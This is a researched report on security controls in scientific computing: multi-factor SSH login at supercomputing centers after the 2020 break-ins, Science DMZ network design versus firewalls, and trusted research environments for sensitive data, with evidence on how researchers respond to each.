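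At Bath, Davenport noted that disabling all SSH keys "would cause significant user friction." After the university told users of the machine to change their passwords, he personally dealt with one troubled user, which he thought was "good going." Others may have gone to the service desk, which opened outside its normal hours to help.

Centers that had found no intruders also tightened their rules. In Flanders, VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) reported that repeated checks had found nothing abnormal but announced that VSC would revoke all existing keys a week later. From that afternoon, VSC blocked connections from outside university networks and most Belgian internet providers. A collaborator abroad had to use a university VPN, register through a web page or ask staff for an exception. Operators of automated programs could also ask for an exception.

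### Two kinds of key at Karlsruhe

KIT banned SSH keys when its machines came back online in June 2020, which cut off the automated workflows that depended on them. KIT (2020) announced in mid-August that keys were allowed again. By then, groups that relied on outside programs had lost about three months, roughly two of them to the ban and the rest to the shutdown. Buchmüller and colleagues, who worked at the center, wrote that extra security "should never interfere with or restrict the scientists." They spent six weeks building a login system that would allow keys again.

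Users now had to register their keys on a central website, which could enforce expiry dates. There were two types of key. Interactive keys were for people and could run any command, but only after the user had entered a one-time code and a password, which unlocked all of that user's interactive keys for an hour. Command keys were for programs and needed no one-time code, but each could run only a single command, from one internet address or a small group of addresses, and an administrator had to approve each key.

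| Key | Lifetime | When a person must enter a code | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional SSH key | No expiry | Never | None |
| NERSC, standard | 24 hours | To get the key | None on ordinary use |
| NERSC, longer | Set by staff, such as one week | To get the key | Approved users only |
| KIT interactive (2020) | Six months | To unlock it for an hour | None on commands |
| KIT command (2020) | One month | Never | One command, fixed addresses, staff approval |

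NERSC limits how long a stolen key works, while KIT also limits what a program's key can do. For example, a command key might only allow a program to copy files out of one folder. This restriction matters because the 2020 intruders had broken into some of the outside servers that sent jobs to the supercomputers. An intruder on such a server would connect from an approved address but could still run only the approved command. KIT's approach suits a nightly backup better than exploratory work, in which a scientist may not know the next command in advance.

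In her conference slides, Buchmüller (2020) gave three examples of problems with the new login. One user could not register a device because of a faulty server setting, which KIT fixed two days before the launch. Others lost the only device they had registered. The server also rejected some codes from users who had registered many devices, because KIT had set its limits too low. All three problems affected people who were trying to comply, but Buchmüller chose the examples, and users who objected on principle may not have contacted support.

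KIT has since loosened the one-hour limit. bwHPC's *Registration/SSH*, the current guide for the region's clusters, lists a limit of eight hours for KIT's bwUniCluster 3.0 and 12 hours for two other clusters. Command keys still need approval. The wider login system now serves more than 38,000 registered users, according to KIT's *RegApp*.

### Opinion after the attack

The break-ins led some centers to change their rules quickly, but there is little evidence that they affected scientists' opinions. No before-and-after survey of users is available, and the danger was already familiar. In *Improved grid security posture through multi-factor authentication*, Hazlewood, Kovatch and colleagues had pointed to an attack in 2004 and 2005 that spread across an American research network through reusable passwords. Fifteen years after that attack, many centers still had no second login step.

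In the undated presentation *MFA for SSH at Diamond Light Source*, Thorne cited several high-profile incidents in the field as a reason to adopt multi-factor login at the UK's national synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays for experiments. He reported that many users and staff were "not keen on the idea, even now," and that some stakeholders still needed convincing. This is one engineer's impression, but he had no reason to exaggerate opposition to his own plan. Visiting scientists were also a practical problem because the laboratory's existing system covered only staff.

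ARCHER's successor, ARCHER2, did not require multi-factor login until December 6, 2023, more than three and a half years after the attack. Users then needed a one-time code as well as their SSH key (ARCHER2, 2023). The burden was moderate. According to EPCC's *Connecting to ARCHER2 and transferring data* (2023), users had to enter a code only once every ten hours from each computer.

The service's user survey was open at the time. *ARCHER2 User Survey 2022* (Whiting, 2024) reports 81 responses between October 2023 and January 2024, with an average satisfaction score of 4.4 out of 5. One respondent, who also asked repeatedly for help with workflow tools, called multi-factor login "a big hassle" that "makes automation even more difficult than it already was." In the next survey, *ARCHER2 User Survey 2024/2025* (Whiting, 2025), the score was 4.6 among 40 respondents, none of whom mentioned multi-factor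 login.

Those results show that satisfaction did not collapse among the people who replied, but they do not show that users approve of the second step. Neither survey included a question about it, and about half of the first survey period came before the requirement. The one complaint is still useful because it concerns automation, where the campus studies of Duo are least informative.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

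Multi-factor login is now common at supercomputing centers, but practice varies widely. LRZ's *Two-factor Authentication* requires it for SSH at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, one of the centers that reported an incident in 2020. The University of Cambridge's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)* asks for a code in addition to a password or key. In Göttingen, GWDG's *What 2FA methods are available?* still describes "limited support."

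TU Darmstadt's *2FA at Lichtenberg HPC* (2025) announced a mandatory second factor for password logins from December 8, 2025, with no change for SSH key logins. The exemption spares automated work, but it leaves a gap because the 2020 intruders used stolen keys to move between centers.

Many centers that require a code ask for it about once per working day. NERSC's keys last 24 hours, ARCHER2 allows ten hours and the German clusters eight to twelve. Short-lived keys are also spreading. WAYF, the Danish academic login service, says that users of EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing program, will log in through their home institutions and automatically receive a short-lived SSH certificate.

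Centers may eventually replace typed codes, because a user can be tricked into entering one on a fake login page. NSF's 2025 guide calls for methods that resist phishing, and two of the German clusters already accept hardware keys that do. The keys are valid for 720 days. At each login, the user has to touch the device instead of entering a code or password, which is easier for a person at a desk but impossible for an unattended script.

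### Uncounted workarounds

Centers publish their successes but seldom measure workarounds, some of which are hard to tell apart from normal use. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* encourages people to generate codes on a different machine from the one they connect with, but it also lists password managers that can produce the codes and notes that Apple's Safari browser can fill in both the password and the code. A laptop set up this way holds both the password and the means of generating codes, so an intruder who controls it may need nothing else to log in.

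An authenticator app calculates each code from the time and a stored secret, so a script with a copy of the secret and the password could log in all night. Its logins would look like ordinary multi-factor logins to the center.

An official route for automated work reduces the temptation to improvise. NSC, a Swedish supercomputing center, publishes instructions for unattended logins alongside its two-factor rules. NERSC offers shared accounts for collaborations, and each member uses their own password and code to get a key to the account, so nobody has to share a password. Whether scientists use these routes or improvise depends partly on how long approval takes and how often staff refuse requests. The centers have those figures in their request systems, and they also have records of how much each group used the machines before and after the deadline.

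## Protecting fast research networks without a firewall in the path

How much a firewall slows large file transfers is easier to measure than scientists' opinions of a second login step, because anyone can time a transfer with and without the firewall in the path. A firewall can accidentally discard traffic that its rules allow, and over long distances a few such losses can slow a transfer to a small fraction of the speed the network could support.

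### How a few lost packets slow a transfer

Computers send a file as a stream of packets. Most scientific transfers use TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which limits how many packets can be awaiting confirmation from the receiver at once. This limit, called the window, grows by about one packet per round trip, the time it takes to send a packet and get its confirmation back. When a packet goes missing, TCP treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window.

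Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997), in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, worked out the effect on speed. If losses come at regular intervals, the window climbs from W/2 packets to W and then falls back. Each cycle lasts W/2 round trips and delivers 3W²/8 packets. Since each cycle ends with one lost packet, 3W²/8 equals 1/p, where p is the share of packets lost. Solving for W and dividing the data sent by the time taken gives:

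throughput = C × (segment size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √p)

Segment size is the amount of data in one packet, and C is a constant, about 1.22 in this derivation. In practice C is usually below 1, so engineers often omit it and treat the result as a maximum.

Suppose a transfer uses 1,460-byte segments over a path with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, and one packet in 22,000 goes missing:

1. A segment of 1,460 bytes is 11,680 bits. Dividing by 0.05 seconds gives 233,600 bits per second.
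2. The square root of 22,000 is about 148.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 35 million bits (35 megabits) per second.

The speed is the same even on a link that can carry 10 gigabits per second, so the transfer uses about a third of 1 percent of the link. A terabyte would take 2.7 days instead of 13 minutes. Mathis and colleagues give values from 0.87 to 1.31 for the omitted constant, depending on how the losses are spaced and how often the receiver confirms packets, so the speed would be between about 30 and 45 megabits per second.

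Distance affects throughput as much as packet loss does. The same loss rate would still allow about 1.7 gigabits per second with a round trip of one millisecond, as on a campus. A technician who tests a firewall from the next building may therefore find little wrong with it. TCP could fill the 10-gigabit link with a 50-millisecond round trip only if it lost no more than about one packet in 1.8 billion.

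The loss rate in the example comes from a real fault in a router, not a firewall. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) reports that a failing part caused a router on ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, to drop one packet in 22,000. The router's own error monitoring did not detect the problem, and engineers found it only with a separate test for lost packets.

Firewalls tend to lose packets because large transfers arrive in bursts. Many firewalls divide traffic among several slower processors, which works well for an office with thousands of small connections. But a burst from one fast scientific computer can exceed what a single processor can handle. The firewall holds the excess in memory and drops packets when the memory is full.

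Newer versions of TCP can send faster at the same loss rate. The formula describes an older method called Reno, according to APNIC's *Modelling BBR's interactions with loss-based congestion control* (2020). CUBIC, a widely used successor, still slows down after a loss. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead estimates how fast the path can carry data and sends at about that rate, so an occasional lost packet slows it much less. Mishra, Tiu and Leong expected CUBIC to remain in use alongside BBR (*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, 2022). Scientists can also use programs that open several connections at once. Eight connections with the same loss rate could together carry about 280 megabits per second, still under 3 percent of the link's capacity.

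### The Science DMZ

Dart and colleagues advised universities to move large transfers away from the campus firewall. In networking, a DMZ (short for "demilitarized zone") is a small network between an organization's private network and the internet. ESnet engineers developed a version for research, the Science DMZ, in 2010. It has four parts:

1. **A separate network zone.** It sits beside the router that connects the campus to the outside world, so large files pass through few devices.
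2. **Dedicated transfer machines.** These run transfer software and little else. Nobody reads email or edits documents on them.
3. **Constant measurement.** Test computers check speed and packet loss between sites, which reveals faults like the one on ESnet.
4. **Security designed for this traffic.** The router filters connections, and an intrusion detection system watches a copy of the traffic for signs of attack.

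The router filters traffic with an access list, a set of rules about which internet addresses may connect and which ports (numbered entry points for programs) they may use. Modern routers can do this without slowing the traffic. Dart and colleagues argued that a firewall would add very little for these machines. To let a transfer program through a firewall, an administrator opens it to particular addresses and port numbers, and an access list can enforce the same rule. Office computers stay behind the ordinary firewall.

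Dart and colleagues supported the design with four cases:

| Site | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Boulder | 1–2 megabytes per second | About 395 megabytes per second | New transfer machine and software, outside the firewall |
| NERSC and Oak Ridge National Laboratory | More than a workday for one 33-gigabyte file | 200 megabytes per second | Dedicated transfer machines at both sites |
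| Penn State College of Engineering | About 50 megabits per second | Nearly 5 times faster inbound, nearly 12 times outbound | One firewall setting |
| University of Colorado physics group | Packet loss at busy times | Nearly the full speed of each connection | A fix to a network switch and changes to the network layout |

The faster transfers made it practical for the NOAA team to bring 170 terabytes of weather forecasts back from NERSC, which would have taken at least 2.7 years at the old speed and about five days at the new one. But the team also changed the machine and the software when it bypassed the firewall, so the bypass may not account for the whole 200-fold gain in speed.

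The other three cases are weaker evidence against firewalls. At Penn State, the firewall caused the slowdown, but not by dropping packets. One of its settings altered the part of a packet that controls how far the TCP window can grow, which held the window at 64 kilobytes. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that limits a transfer to about 52 megabits per second, almost exactly what users were getting. Engineers turned the setting off and kept the firewall. The Colorado physicists were already outside their campus firewall. At NERSC and Oak Ridge, transfers became at least 20 times faster for many collaborations, but Dart and colleagues did not mention a firewall there.

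Zurawski, Kissel and colleagues (2025) report a later, fairer comparison in *Improving Data Mobility Through Modern Security Infrastructure*. They sent test data from Chicago to a supercomputing conference in Atlanta, once without a firewall and once through each of three new high-end models. They ran each test with both 1,500-byte packets, the usual size in offices, and the 9,000-byte packets popular on research networks. The table shows speeds in gigabits per second, first with the older internet addressing system (IPv4) and then with the newer one (IPv6).

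| | 1,500-byte packets | 9,000-byte packets |
|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 87 / 92 | 99 / 98 |
| Palo Alto PA-7500 | 83 / 84 | 98 / 98 |
| Fortinet FortiGate 4801F | 86 / 86 | 76 / 68 |
| Cisco Secure Firewall 4245 | 12 / no result | 66 / 35 |

With large packets, the Palo Alto firewall barely reduced transfer speed, while the other two reduced it by 23 to 65 percent. The Cisco result for small packets reflects a configuration problem that Zurawski and colleagues had no time to fix. They mostly used default settings and called the results inconclusive. Still, the Palo Alto result shows that a firewall no longer has to slow fast transfers severely.

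ESnet's *Science DMZ Security* (2025) states that all three models can handle 100-gigabit flows at full speed, a better result than the test found for two of them. It still advises against using them, because each can easily cost more than \$1 million.

### Watching traffic at Berkeley Lab

The intrusion detection in a Science DMZ builds on an older practice at Berkeley Lab. Many organizations set their firewall to refuse any connection that no rule allows. Since 1996, the laboratory has instead watched its traffic with a program called Bro and blocked outside computers that behave like attackers. Vern Paxson wrote Bro at the laboratory, and its developers later renamed it Zeek. Tierney, Paxson and Rothfuss, in *An Overview of the Bro Intrusion Detection System*, explained how it works:

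1. A tap on the fiber-optic cable copies all the traffic. The original continues without delay.
2. Bro turns the copied packets into a list of events, such as a login or a request for a web page.
3. A script containing the laboratory's policy compares each event with earlier ones.
4. If the events look like an attack, Bro can alert staff or have the router block the sender's address.

In one example, an outside computer tried to plant a copy of the Windows command program on a web server, and Bro triggered a block within the same second. The script can also take the target into account, for instance by ignoring an attack on Microsoft's web software if the server runs something else. The laboratory kept some fixed blocks on high-risk ports as well.

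With this approach, scientists can start most new services without asking for a firewall change. But Bro acts only after suspicious traffic has arrived, and it may not recognize a new kind of attack. A firewall that blocks everything by default would stop even an unfamiliar attack on a service that nobody meant to expose.

Faster networks made monitoring harder. *100G Intrusion Detection* (Stoffer, Sharma and Krous, 2015) describes how Berkeley Lab adapted Bro to a 100-gigabit connection by splitting the copied traffic among 50 processes on five computers. At peak times, each process examined about 400 megabits per second. When Bro identifies a very large transfer, it stops receiving most of the data and follows only the packets that control the connection, so the laboratory still has a record of the transfer but does not inspect most of its contents. The equipment cost less than \$400,000,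 not counting the staff who built and run the system.

NERSC also listed "no firewall" as a principle for access to its supercomputers (Mellander and Campbell, 2011, *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment*). Its security staff assumed that attackers would obtain users' passwords, and relied on responding quickly. Because SSH encrypts its traffic, they also modified the SSH server so that they could monitor sessions from inside the machine. This monitoring takes none of users' time, but it can raise privacy objections, as network monitoring did at UC Berkeley.

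### Security objections

Many security officers are uneasy about a network zone with no firewall. Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues (2022) reported in *Science DMZ*, a Trusted CI guide, that managers often ask, "How can I be sure this design is secure?" They answer that "no firewall, period" is a misunderstanding, because access lists and intrusion detection together perform a firewall's main functions.

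An advanced firewall can follow a whole connection and look inside the packets, whereas an access list checks little more than addresses and ports. But in *Performant Perimeter Security for HL-LHC* (2025), written about the computing sites that serve the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, ESnet engineer Eli Dart argued that firewalls have no tools for analyzing the collider's traffic and cannot see inside it anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a firewall for its inspection features, but encryption also limits the network monitor Zeek, which may see only which machines exchanged data, when and how much.

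The design therefore depends on the security of the transfer machines themselves. The access list will not protect a machine that has an unpatched flaw in a program outsiders are allowed to reach. Abhinit and colleagues recommended running as few programs as possible, scanning the machines regularly for weaknesses and automatically blocking addresses after repeated failed logins. Dart added that these machines offer attackers few targets, and that firewalls have security flaws of their own. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on somebody keeping the machines up to date. Abhinit and colleagues acknowledged that Zeek also takes specialized expertise, which small projects rarely have.

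Science DMZs can also vary widely between sites. ESnet's *Best Practices for Science DMZ Security* (2025) recommends "some or all" of a list of protections, depending on the risk to the data. A campus that installs a fast connection and an access list but never looks at its logs has adopted only the convenient parts of the design. Neither Dart nor Abhinit and colleagues gave figures comparing break-ins on Science DMZs with those on networks behind firewalls, so the evidence for the design's speed is much better than for its safety.

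A fast path out of the campus also helps intruders, because anyone who takes over a transfer machine can copy its data quickly. This matters little if the data are public, but it would matter a great deal to an AI company that limits outgoing traffic to protect its models.

### Adoption and renewed pressure for firewalls

NSF helped the Science DMZ spread through a funding program that began in 2012. The first round paid for about 20 Science DMZs, according to Dart and colleagues, and NSF has since funded several more rounds. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes transfer machines outside the firewall as typical of scientific computing. Zurawski (2026) was still teaching much the same design in January of that year.

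Some newer projects extend the idea. *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021) describes a University of Michigan project that tried to give all campus users both border security and fast connections, instead of reserving speed for a separate zone. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) describes transfer machines linked by a dedicated network that bypasses the campus security devices. RED-ONION's developers still have to work out how many users can share it.

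*Performant Perimeter Security* (Dart, March 2026) gives an example of the transfers this design now makes routine: one user moved 768 terabytes from Oak Ridge to NERSC in about 39 hours. Storage is often the slowest part of such transfers, so some projects now send data straight from a remote site into a running calculation. These calculations need a fast connection the whole time they run, so a slow firewall affects them more.

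Dart also warned that campus security teams will try to eliminate Science DMZs, often arguing that "the firewall is faster now." The Atlanta test suggests that they are sometimes right. In 2025 he had reported that security staff were pressing some of the collider's computing sites to put everything behind a firewall. Those sites expect to need 400 gigabits per second in 2029, four times the speed in the Atlanta test, so a firewall that is fast enough today may need replacing within a few years.

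### What fast transfers reveal about scientists

The Science DMZ requires scientists to use approved transfer software, but its filtering and monitoring happen in the background. Their willingness to use a faster route is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a control that slows them down. It is also not clear that they approve of the monitoring, since many may not know about it. Network engineers and security officers have done most of the arguing over the design, with the engineers speaking for the scientists.

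A slow firewall can do harm even when nobody complains. In Dart's experience, most users with slow transfers never ask for help and "just suffer in silence or change to fit limitations." Many believe that nothing better is possible. At Penn State, one partner institute reported the problem, and the repair sped up transfers for many other users. Dart gave no figures for how common this is and admitted that it is hard to find evidence of what users would have done with a faster connection. If a scientist quietly gives up on a large dataset and analyzes a small sample instead, the loss will not appear in a survey of complaints or a security log.

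## Secure environments for sensitive research data

Many owners of medical, tax and school records let researchers analyze the data only inside a secure environment, a closed computing space that researchers log into from outside and cannot freely copy anything out of. Its purpose is almost the opposite of a Science DMZ's, which is to move large files between institutions as fast as possible. British institutions usually call it a trusted research environment or a data safe haven, and American universities often call it a secure enclave. DARE UK, a British program that develops these environments, surveyed 63 organizations in 2025 for its review of the field.

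Few academics ever work under stricter computing rules than those of secure environments. Researchers generally accept these rules because they can't get the data any other way, so their use of a secure environment, like compliance with a login mandate, is weak evidence that they approve.

### One project from start to finish

*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a design from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The design creates a separate environment for each piece of work and deletes the stored data at the end, whereas some facilities keep a permanent collection of data that many projects share. Each environment's controls can therefore match the sensitivity of its work, which the design divides into five tiers.

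| | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Public, or intended for publication | Coded personal data that almost certainly cannot be traced to anyone | Identifiable personal data, sensitive commercial data | Data whose exposure could endanger people |
| Where researchers connect from | Anywhere | University network | Research offices with controlled entry | A secure room |
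| Researcher's own laptop | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Internet access from inside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software packages | Any | Copy of the public collections, up to six weeks old | Approved list only | Approved list only |
| Copy and paste to own computer | Allowed with permission | Against the rules, but possible | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose a team wants to use hospital records to find out why some patients return soon after surgery. The hospital uploads the records directly into a Tier 3 environment, even if it thinks a lower tier would be enough. The project leader, a hospital representative and an independent referee then separately answer the same questions, and each arrives at a tier. Analysis should start only when they agree on the tier. If they cannot agree, Arenas and colleagues advise the leader to seriously consider dropping the project, and apply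 the strictest proposed tier if it goes ahead.

They classify the planned work as well as the data, because an analysis can reveal more than the data it starts from. Social media posts may be public, for example, but a list of people whose posts suggest an undiagnosed neurological condition is highly sensitive. If the team later adds a dataset or changes its question, everyone has to classify the work again.

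The referee is included because the hospital and the researchers have lopsided incentives. A hospital loses no research time when the tier is too strict, and it can blame slow progress on the researchers. The researchers suffer less from a leak, so they have reason to prefer a tier that is too lax. Referees would come from other research teams and work unpaid, as reviewers of scientific papers do. Arenas and colleagues admitted that this custom might be hard to establish.

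Every team member takes training in handling data. At Tier 3 and above, both the project manager and the hospital must approve each person, so a student who joins halfway through has to wait for both approvals.

Researchers then log in with two-factor authentication and see a remote desktop, a window showing the screen of a computer inside the environment. The design prohibits SSH at Tier 2 and above because an SSH connection can carry files as easily as typed commands. The Turing Institute's own version, built on Microsoft's cloud service, was stricter than the general design and blocked copying and pasting at Tier 2 as well. These controls do not prevent someone from photographing the screen, and only Tier 4 requires people to leave their phones outside.

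The environment has no internet access, so a command that normally downloads a Python package would fail. The environment therefore keeps its own copies of the public software collections. At Tier 2, a short delay before new releases appear gives other people time to discover malicious code in them. A long delay would also hold back security fixes, so the design speeds up critical ones. Arenas and colleagues noted another drawback of delays, since researchers are often early adopters of new packages.

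To bring in code of their own, researchers use what the design calls an airlock:

1. The researcher uploads the code to a storage area that they can write to but not read.
2. The system ends their access to that area.
3. The project leader reviews the code, and at Tier 3 and above a referee does too.
4. The system makes the code available inside the environment, where nobody can alter the reviewed copy.

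Anything that leaves the environment, even a single graph, counts as new data that needs its own classification. The team can publish it only if it belongs in Tier 0 or 1. A referee examines the file together with the script that produced it. The hospital can approve an expected kind of result in advance, such as a summary table, so the team doesn't have to ask each time. A trained AI model needs more expert review because it may retain details of the patients in its training data.

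### Workaround breach

Arenas and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for a workaround that puts data at risk, such as when a well-meaning researcher copies a dataset to a personal laptop. They treat it as a danger alongside accidents and deliberate attacks. At Tier 2, they rank it as one of the two most significant risks, together with data wrongly believed to be anonymous. Their users were good programmers who could probably defeat many technical barriers.

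If a university puts harmless data in a strict tier, researchers may decide the rules are pointless and stop following them, leaving the data less safe than under a milder rule. Arenas and colleagues also held that an institution is morally responsible for a leak even when the researcher ignored a policy to use the secure environment. They wanted to make the environment good enough that people would choose it.

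They supplemented goodwill with technical barriers. They favored barriers such as disabling copy and paste, which a determined person could get past, because these still stop people from copying data without thinking. They blocked file transfers over SSH outright because transfers are so convenient that people would probably break a rule against them.

The design is based on the assumption that workaround breaches will happen, but Arenas and colleagues did not report how often they do. Ritchie (2024), in *Home and remote access*, found similar expectations in 2022 interviews with British secure facilities. All the facilities that offered a remote desktop let approved researchers on the same project share their screens with one another, but none had a formal policy on it. Staff expected researchers to share screens even if it were banned, because it saves so much time, and they could not detect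 it.

According to Ritchie, researchers are careful not to abuse screen sharing because they know they could lose it. He was less confident about rules that allow home access only from one registered address. Such a rule excludes a researcher visiting another university, even on a secure connection, and Ritchie thought many people might ignore it. A rule against working in public places or on public Wi-Fi addresses the actual danger and is easier to accept. But he had no evidence of how well researchers follow either kind of rule.

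### Checking what leaves

A table can identify people without naming them. If a table of a rare disease by town and age shows one patient in her forties in a small town, her neighbors may be able to work out who she is. Two tables that are harmless separately can also identify someone when compared. If one covers 20 patients and a later version covers the same group without one person, anyone with both tables can subtract one from the other to learn about that person. Output checkers look for problems like these before a researcher can take results out of the secure environment.

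According to DARE UK's *SACRO*, two expert staff usually check each output, which is expensive for the facility and can delay researchers. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) wrote *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for the staff who run these checks, and considered whether checking is worth doing. They accepted that the risk from genuine research results is very low, and found little evidence so far that a disclosure through such results would have very serious effects.

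Two other reasons for checking outputs have better evidence. Researchers make mistakes when they try to protect identities themselves, "if they can be persuaded to undertake this at all." Data owners and the public also now expect secure facilities to check outputs, and owners may refuse to deposit data with a facility that does not. Waiting for a checker to approve an obviously safe graph is therefore partly a condition of access to the data, even if that check prevents no harm.

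Green and colleagues recommend several ways to reduce the burden:

- Researchers should submit only their statistics, since a full paper contains a great deal of text that checkers do not need.
- Checkers should look for disclosure risk and leave the quality of the statistics to others.
- A result should need clearance once, without separate intermediate and final stages.
- Checkers should use judgment where a fixed rule would block a safe result.

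Submitting only statistics works less well in practice than in theory because researchers often leave out information that checkers need, such as the number of people behind a weighted average. Training helps. Screen sharing also reduces the checkers' workload, because coauthors can discuss draft results inside the environment and request the release of only the final versions. A few facilities check a random sample of outputs and trust researchers with the rest, but nobody knows how well this works.

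The SACRO project has built software that automates part of the output checking, and DARE UK's *Testing SACRO in the wild* reports encouraging progress with users. Other environments still rely entirely on manual review. In TRACE, described in *FAIR by design (TRACE)*, the data owner reviews every output.

### Waiting for access

Researchers complain about output checks, but the wait for data seems to cause them more trouble. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds many of Britain's data services, surveyed users, and Welpton (2025) summarized the results in *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*. Respondents saw the access process as long, and many believed it takes more than 12 months. They often did not understand all the steps or know how long each should take.

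Official waiting times look shorter than those researchers report. Ritchie's *Data holder perspectives* gives a range of one week to six months for applications to use confidential research data in Britain. Both figures can be right if researchers count everything from their first inquiry to the day the data arrive, including ethical approval, contracts and data preparation, while the office times only its own stage.

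Green (2024) reported in *Future data services* on an ESRC survey of 98 users of British economic and social data, 90 percent of whom worked in higher education. About half worked with controlled data, the most restricted category. Most respondents named time as a barrier to getting data, and nearly half named permission. About a quarter had met no significant barrier. Barriers were more common inside respondents' own institutions than outside them, so a faster secure facility would solve only part of the problem.

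About 70 percent of respondents reported delays that had led to the failure of a project, and half of those said it had happened more than once. This is the most striking figure in the British surveys, but it counts researchers who had ever lost a project, so the share of projects that fail must be much lower. Some respondents skipped questions, and people with a bad experience had more reason to take part. Many also used data that do not require a secure environment. Even so, the result suggests that delay is more than an irritation.

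Researchers contribute to the delay. About half of respondents apply for data only after winning a grant, so the wait uses up funded time. Applying earlier would mean doing paperwork for projects that may never get money. At Green's discussion sessions, one researcher described a wait of nearly two years, caused by legal worries and staff turnover at the data service. A PhD student had changed topic after trying for five years to get the data they needed.

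*The Road to Hell Winds On* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, recording the work involved in two projects that linked national health datasets. The team, at University College London, studies the treatment of people born with heart defects.

| | LAUNCHES | CHAMPION, which reused the LAUNCHES data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed to start | 39 (345 pages) | 44 (445 pages) |
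| Organizations that received them | 11 | 12 |
| Time until the last dataset arrived | 2.5 years | About 3 years and 4 months |
| Further documents during the project | 75 | 92 |
| Fees for data | £55,650 | £24,456 |

The team had expected CHAMPION to be simpler because it already held most of the data. Getting permission to reuse them took a year and ten months, and the remaining datasets took another year and a half. The pandemic caused some of these delays because regulators prioritized COVID-19 research, but others were unrelated. Three of nine data deliveries lacked information the team had requested, and one correction took 17 months. After the team amended its plans, one updated dataset arrived with a month of funding left.

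Some of these delays did not improve security. When a different organization took over one dataset, Taylor and colleagues waited for it to explain how to renew their agreement. Eighteen months later, it told them that the agreement had lapsed and that renewal was urgent. They replied quickly, then waited eight months for a signature. They were technically in breach of their agreement for part of that time, although they had been trying to comply.

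Taylor and colleagues chose their own projects, and few studies combine so many datasets, so their experience was more difficult than most. It was also more about getting permission to obtain and keep data than about working inside a closed system. But the complaint also arises outside Britain. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* describes long, unpredictable waits in the Netherlands, along with repeated requests for information and fees that differ between data holders.

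Combining data from two secure environments is harder still. In *Understanding the barriers researchers face in accessing sensitive data*, van Hemert, Symmons and colleagues (2025) took a test project through a Scottish environment and one run by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Both hold the same legal accreditation, but they differed in how they approve projects, accredit researchers and charge for their services, and one would allow things the other would not. The team also sent a survey to about 6,300 researchers but received 28 replies, far too few to represent researchers' opinions in general.

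In a wider review that included more than 100 interviews with researchers, staff and data owners, the ESRC heard that some projects had been late and that researchers had abandoned others (Welpton, in *Future Data Services*, gives no count of either). The council's report, *Future Data Services Phase 1* (2025), refers to "broken and outdated processes that impede researchers." A funder has little reason to exaggerate the faults of services it pays for, which makes its criticism more credible.

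### Working inside

Researchers who object to being confined to a secure environment need different remedies from those who object to waiting for approval. The first group may need better software in the environment, while the second needs faster approval.

In the ESRC's 2024 survey, complaints about working inside secure environments were mostly about particular shortages. Welpton reported growing frustration with the limited computing power. Respondents found the procedures for importing files and exporting results the most unclear and bureaucratic after those for gaining access. Yet most found it easy to navigate the environment and find their data. More than 80 percent valued the training, which explains why some data are more sensitive than others and why secure environments exist. This suggests that users approve of the explanation, but not necessarily of the controls.

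Needs also vary by field. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed the operators of 22 of the 73 environments they approached. The environments handled conventional statistics on health records well, but researchers increasingly wanted to do other things, such as process images and genomes on graphics processors, install their own programs and take trained AI models away. An economist who runs regressions may hardly notice restrictions that someone developing a neural network meets every day. Operators supplied this account, so it may miss complaints that never reached them.

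Some of these limits are fairly easy to relax. UK Data Service's *SecureLab User Experience Survey* found that users of its secure environment wanted faster processing, faster access, and clearer information about which software was already available. The service responded with a catalog, a simpler form for importing files, and an internal collection of packages for the statistics language R that it updates every week. Users can install these packages without asking anyone, although the environment is still closed to the internet.

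The largest improvement came from changing where people could work. Before the pandemic, some British facilities required researchers to travel to a supervised room. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes one team that chose already linked data, expecting a quicker project, but could view the data only in a room in Edinburgh. The team used the room over a period of 442 days and ran into several problems that lengthened the work.

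During the pandemic, the facilities that already offered remote access also let people work from home. Ritchie reports that this greatly increased productivity, because researchers no longer had to travel and could work in short sessions or outside office hours. Home access also helped disabled researchers and people with little free time. The facilities reported no resulting threat to confidentiality, and all had kept home access.

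This is the closest thing to an experiment on confinement. Researchers still could not copy data out of the closed environment, but a major source of complaint disappeared. This suggests that many researchers can tolerate a closed system if they can use it from their own desk. However, Ritchie did not formally interview researchers for this review and gave no measurements of productivity. A facility also cannot see who is standing behind a researcher at home, so the lack of reported problems does not prove there were none.

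Some data owners still insist on a supervised room. British universities have 21 SafePods for this purpose, each a metal box about a third the size of a shipping container, with a camera, a biometric door lock and a telephone to a help desk. Researchers can use one only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays, cannot share their screens, and may have to book weeks ahead. Demand did not fall as home access spread, partly because owners insisted on supervised rooms and partly because many universities had not signed the agreements that remote access requires. Ritchie argued that owners should have to justify such restrictions with evidence.

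Confinement and delay are connected. Researchers wait for output checks only because they cannot copy results out themselves, and they wait for software reviews only because the environment has no internet connection. A facility can therefore make confinement less burdensome without loosening it, by hiring more checkers or providing more software packages. The available studies suggest that delay is the more common complaint, but they are likely to miss the people who dislike confinement most, because scientists who refuse to work in a closed environment never become its users.

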